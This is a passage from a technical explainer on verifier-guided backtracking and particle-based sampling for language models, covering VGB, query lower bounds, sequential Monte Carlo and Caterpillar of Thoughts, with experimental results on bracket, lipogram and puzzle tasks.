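VGB's completions were highly accurate and varied, while best-of-8 kept producing the same few. But when complete outputs can be checked, restarting the forward sampler after each failure is more efficient, taking about 29 steps per correct completion, a fourteenth of what VGB needs. The momentum version of VGB, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, closes much of this gap.

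A second bracket test used an outcome verifier to ensure that all outputs were valid. It measured how well their distribution matched the target, using the error in where opening brackets occurred. VGB had a lower error than the forward sampler on all 12 prefixes, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. It took 416 steps on average, while ordinary rejection sampling, which has no such error, took 604. Saving about a third of the steps is a modest gain, since VGB needs a trained verifier and its outputs are still biased. The momentum version was faster but no closer to the target than the forward sampler.

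In the bracket task, a sampler can also detect a mistake before the end. In one set of runs, the forward sampler made its first fatal error most often at positions 4, 5, 6 and 8 of 17, and the average score dropped soon afterwards.

The gains were smaller when the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote Python test cases for a list function. VGB's error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for the forward sampler, a gap of about two standard errors. The mix of data types and the share of different outputs were about the same for both methods. In a related test of accuracy, VGB had an advantage when the verifier's input was the average of the generator's internal states over all the tokens written so far, but not when it was only the latest state.

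The last experiment used no trained verifier. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", and succeeded in 6 of 10,000 unconstrained attempts. Masking every token that contains an "e" guarantees success but can produce awkward text, such as "two hamburgars". The prefix up to "hamburg" contains no "e", but the natural next letter is "e".

Here VGB gave each prefix without an "e" the score α^(32 − h), where h is the prefix's length and α is a constant between 0.1 and 0.5. If the generator puts total probability q on tokens without an "e", each move of the walk erases a token with probability α/(α + q). With α = 0.3, that is 25% when q is 0.9 and 97% when q is 0.01, so the walk tends to backtrack where masking would force an unlikely word. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's text more coherent than masked text for a broad range of α, and a larger Qwen model assigned it a higher probability.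 A very simple score can thus be useful if the sampler can backtrack, although VGB generally took more steps than masking.

### The minimum number of queries

Backtracking takes many queries, and a cleverer sampler cannot avoid most of them. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) proves that if scores are accurate only to within a constant factor, any sampler needs at least about D²/log² D queries to get within total variation distance 0.1 of every target distribution. This answers a question Hayes and Sinclair asked in 2010. With exact scores, a number of queries proportional to D is enough, so constant-factor errors multiply the number of queries needed by almost D.

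In the construction behind this bound, the first bit has a hidden bias, such as a 60% rather than a 40% chance of being 1. A faithful sampler has to reproduce that bias, but the errors in the scores hide it so well that a sampler making too few queries can do little better than guess. The bound applies to faithful sampling, and finding a single valid output may take much less work.

More information about the target can reduce the number of queries. If the sampler knows that the target is one of N candidate distributions, it can generate from their average and compare the scores with what the average predicts. When a score is at least 2R times the prediction, at most half of the candidates can be consistent with it, and the sampler discards the rest. For a fixed vocabulary and R, the number of queries in a refined version is proportional to D × √(log N), ignoring smaller factors. Golowich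 and colleagues present this as a model of test-time training, in which a language model updates its weights while working on a problem. Their algorithm saves queries but not computation, because it has to go through every candidate.

Parallel hardware can reduce the waiting time, even if it doesn't reduce the total work. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial outputs (particles) in parallel and resamples them after each token, copying particles whose scores have risen and dropping those whose scores have fallen. No particle erases a token, but the population can recover from a mistake as long as some other particle avoided it. In the late-score example, half of the particles choose a 1 at each position. One step later, the scores reflect this choice, and resampling raises the share of particles that chose a 1 to the correct 73%.

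Rohatgi and colleagues had left open whether particle methods could match VGB's guarantees. Golowich and colleagues explain that two papers from early 2026 provide an answer. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* and *Reject, Resample, Repeat* both show that particle methods can sample with about D² queries. These queries run in about D rounds of about D parallel queries each, so the number of rounds is close to that of an ordinary left-to-right pass. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* extends the result to scores that are accurate only on average.

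### When keeping one prefix is enough

A sampler that needs only one valid output can use a different score. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) study how an algorithm can reach a target in the fewest steps when it can resume generation from any prefix it has already seen. They score a prefix by the expected number of further steps that the best possible algorithm needs from there. This score is finite exactly when the generator can complete the prefix, so a completability verdict shows only whether the score is finite.

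Given exact costs, the best algorithm keeps the prefix with the lowest cost so far and draws extensions of it until one has a lower cost. It then keeps that extension instead and never returns to an earlier prefix. Going back further can't help, because every abandoned prefix has a higher known cost than the current one. The visited prefixes form a central path with short side branches.

In the earlier ten-bit example with a misleading first bit, finishing takes 9 more steps after a 1 and about a million after a 0. The algorithm redraws the first bit until it gets a 1, which takes two draws on average, so it finishes in 11 steps on average. Tokenwise rejection sampling with a perfect completability verdict takes about 500,000.

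How much error the method can tolerate depends on the kind of error. If each evaluation of a prefix adds fresh random noise, the algorithm can average several evaluations and switch only when the improvement is clear. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that the total work then stays polynomial in the true cost. But a trained verifier usually returns the same score for the same prefix, so averaging would not remove its errors.

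For worst-case errors, cost estimates accurate to within a small percentage are provably not enough for efficient search. One example is a large tree with one target, in which the generator can also move back towards the root. Near the root, the errors make all branches look equally good. The estimates distinguish the right branch only deeper in the tree, where there are exponentially many branches to search. Every wrong branch has a finite cost because the generator can leave it, much as a language model can retract a mistake in free-form reasoning.

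VGB tolerates worst-case errors of a constant factor in v, the probability of success, rather than in the expected number of remaining steps. An estimate of v within a constant factor is much more informative than an estimate of the remaining steps within the same factor. Suppose the task is to write 1,000 zeros with fair coin flips. The expected number of steps at the start is 2,000, so a 10% error amounts to 200 steps, or the progress of 100 correct bits. The success probability doubles with every correct bit, so an error of a factor of two in v amounts to the progress of one bit.

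Because real costs are unknown, the experiments in the paper use a looser method that picks a previously seen state at random, favouring those with good scores, and can therefore return to any earlier state. Using GPT-4 for both methods, the researchers compared it with Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that explores several partial solutions level by level. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the new method solved 81 of 100 puzzles with 15,300 tokens per puzzle, while Tree of Thoughts solved 74 with 19,200. On 20 small crosswords, the new method solved three completely and Tree of Thoughts solved one. The differences in puzzles solved are small enough to be due to chance, though the new method also got 50% of the crossword words right, compared with 39.5%. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 scored partial solutions by estimating how likely they were to succeed, so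 that experiment tested a search guided by estimated success, not by expected cost.
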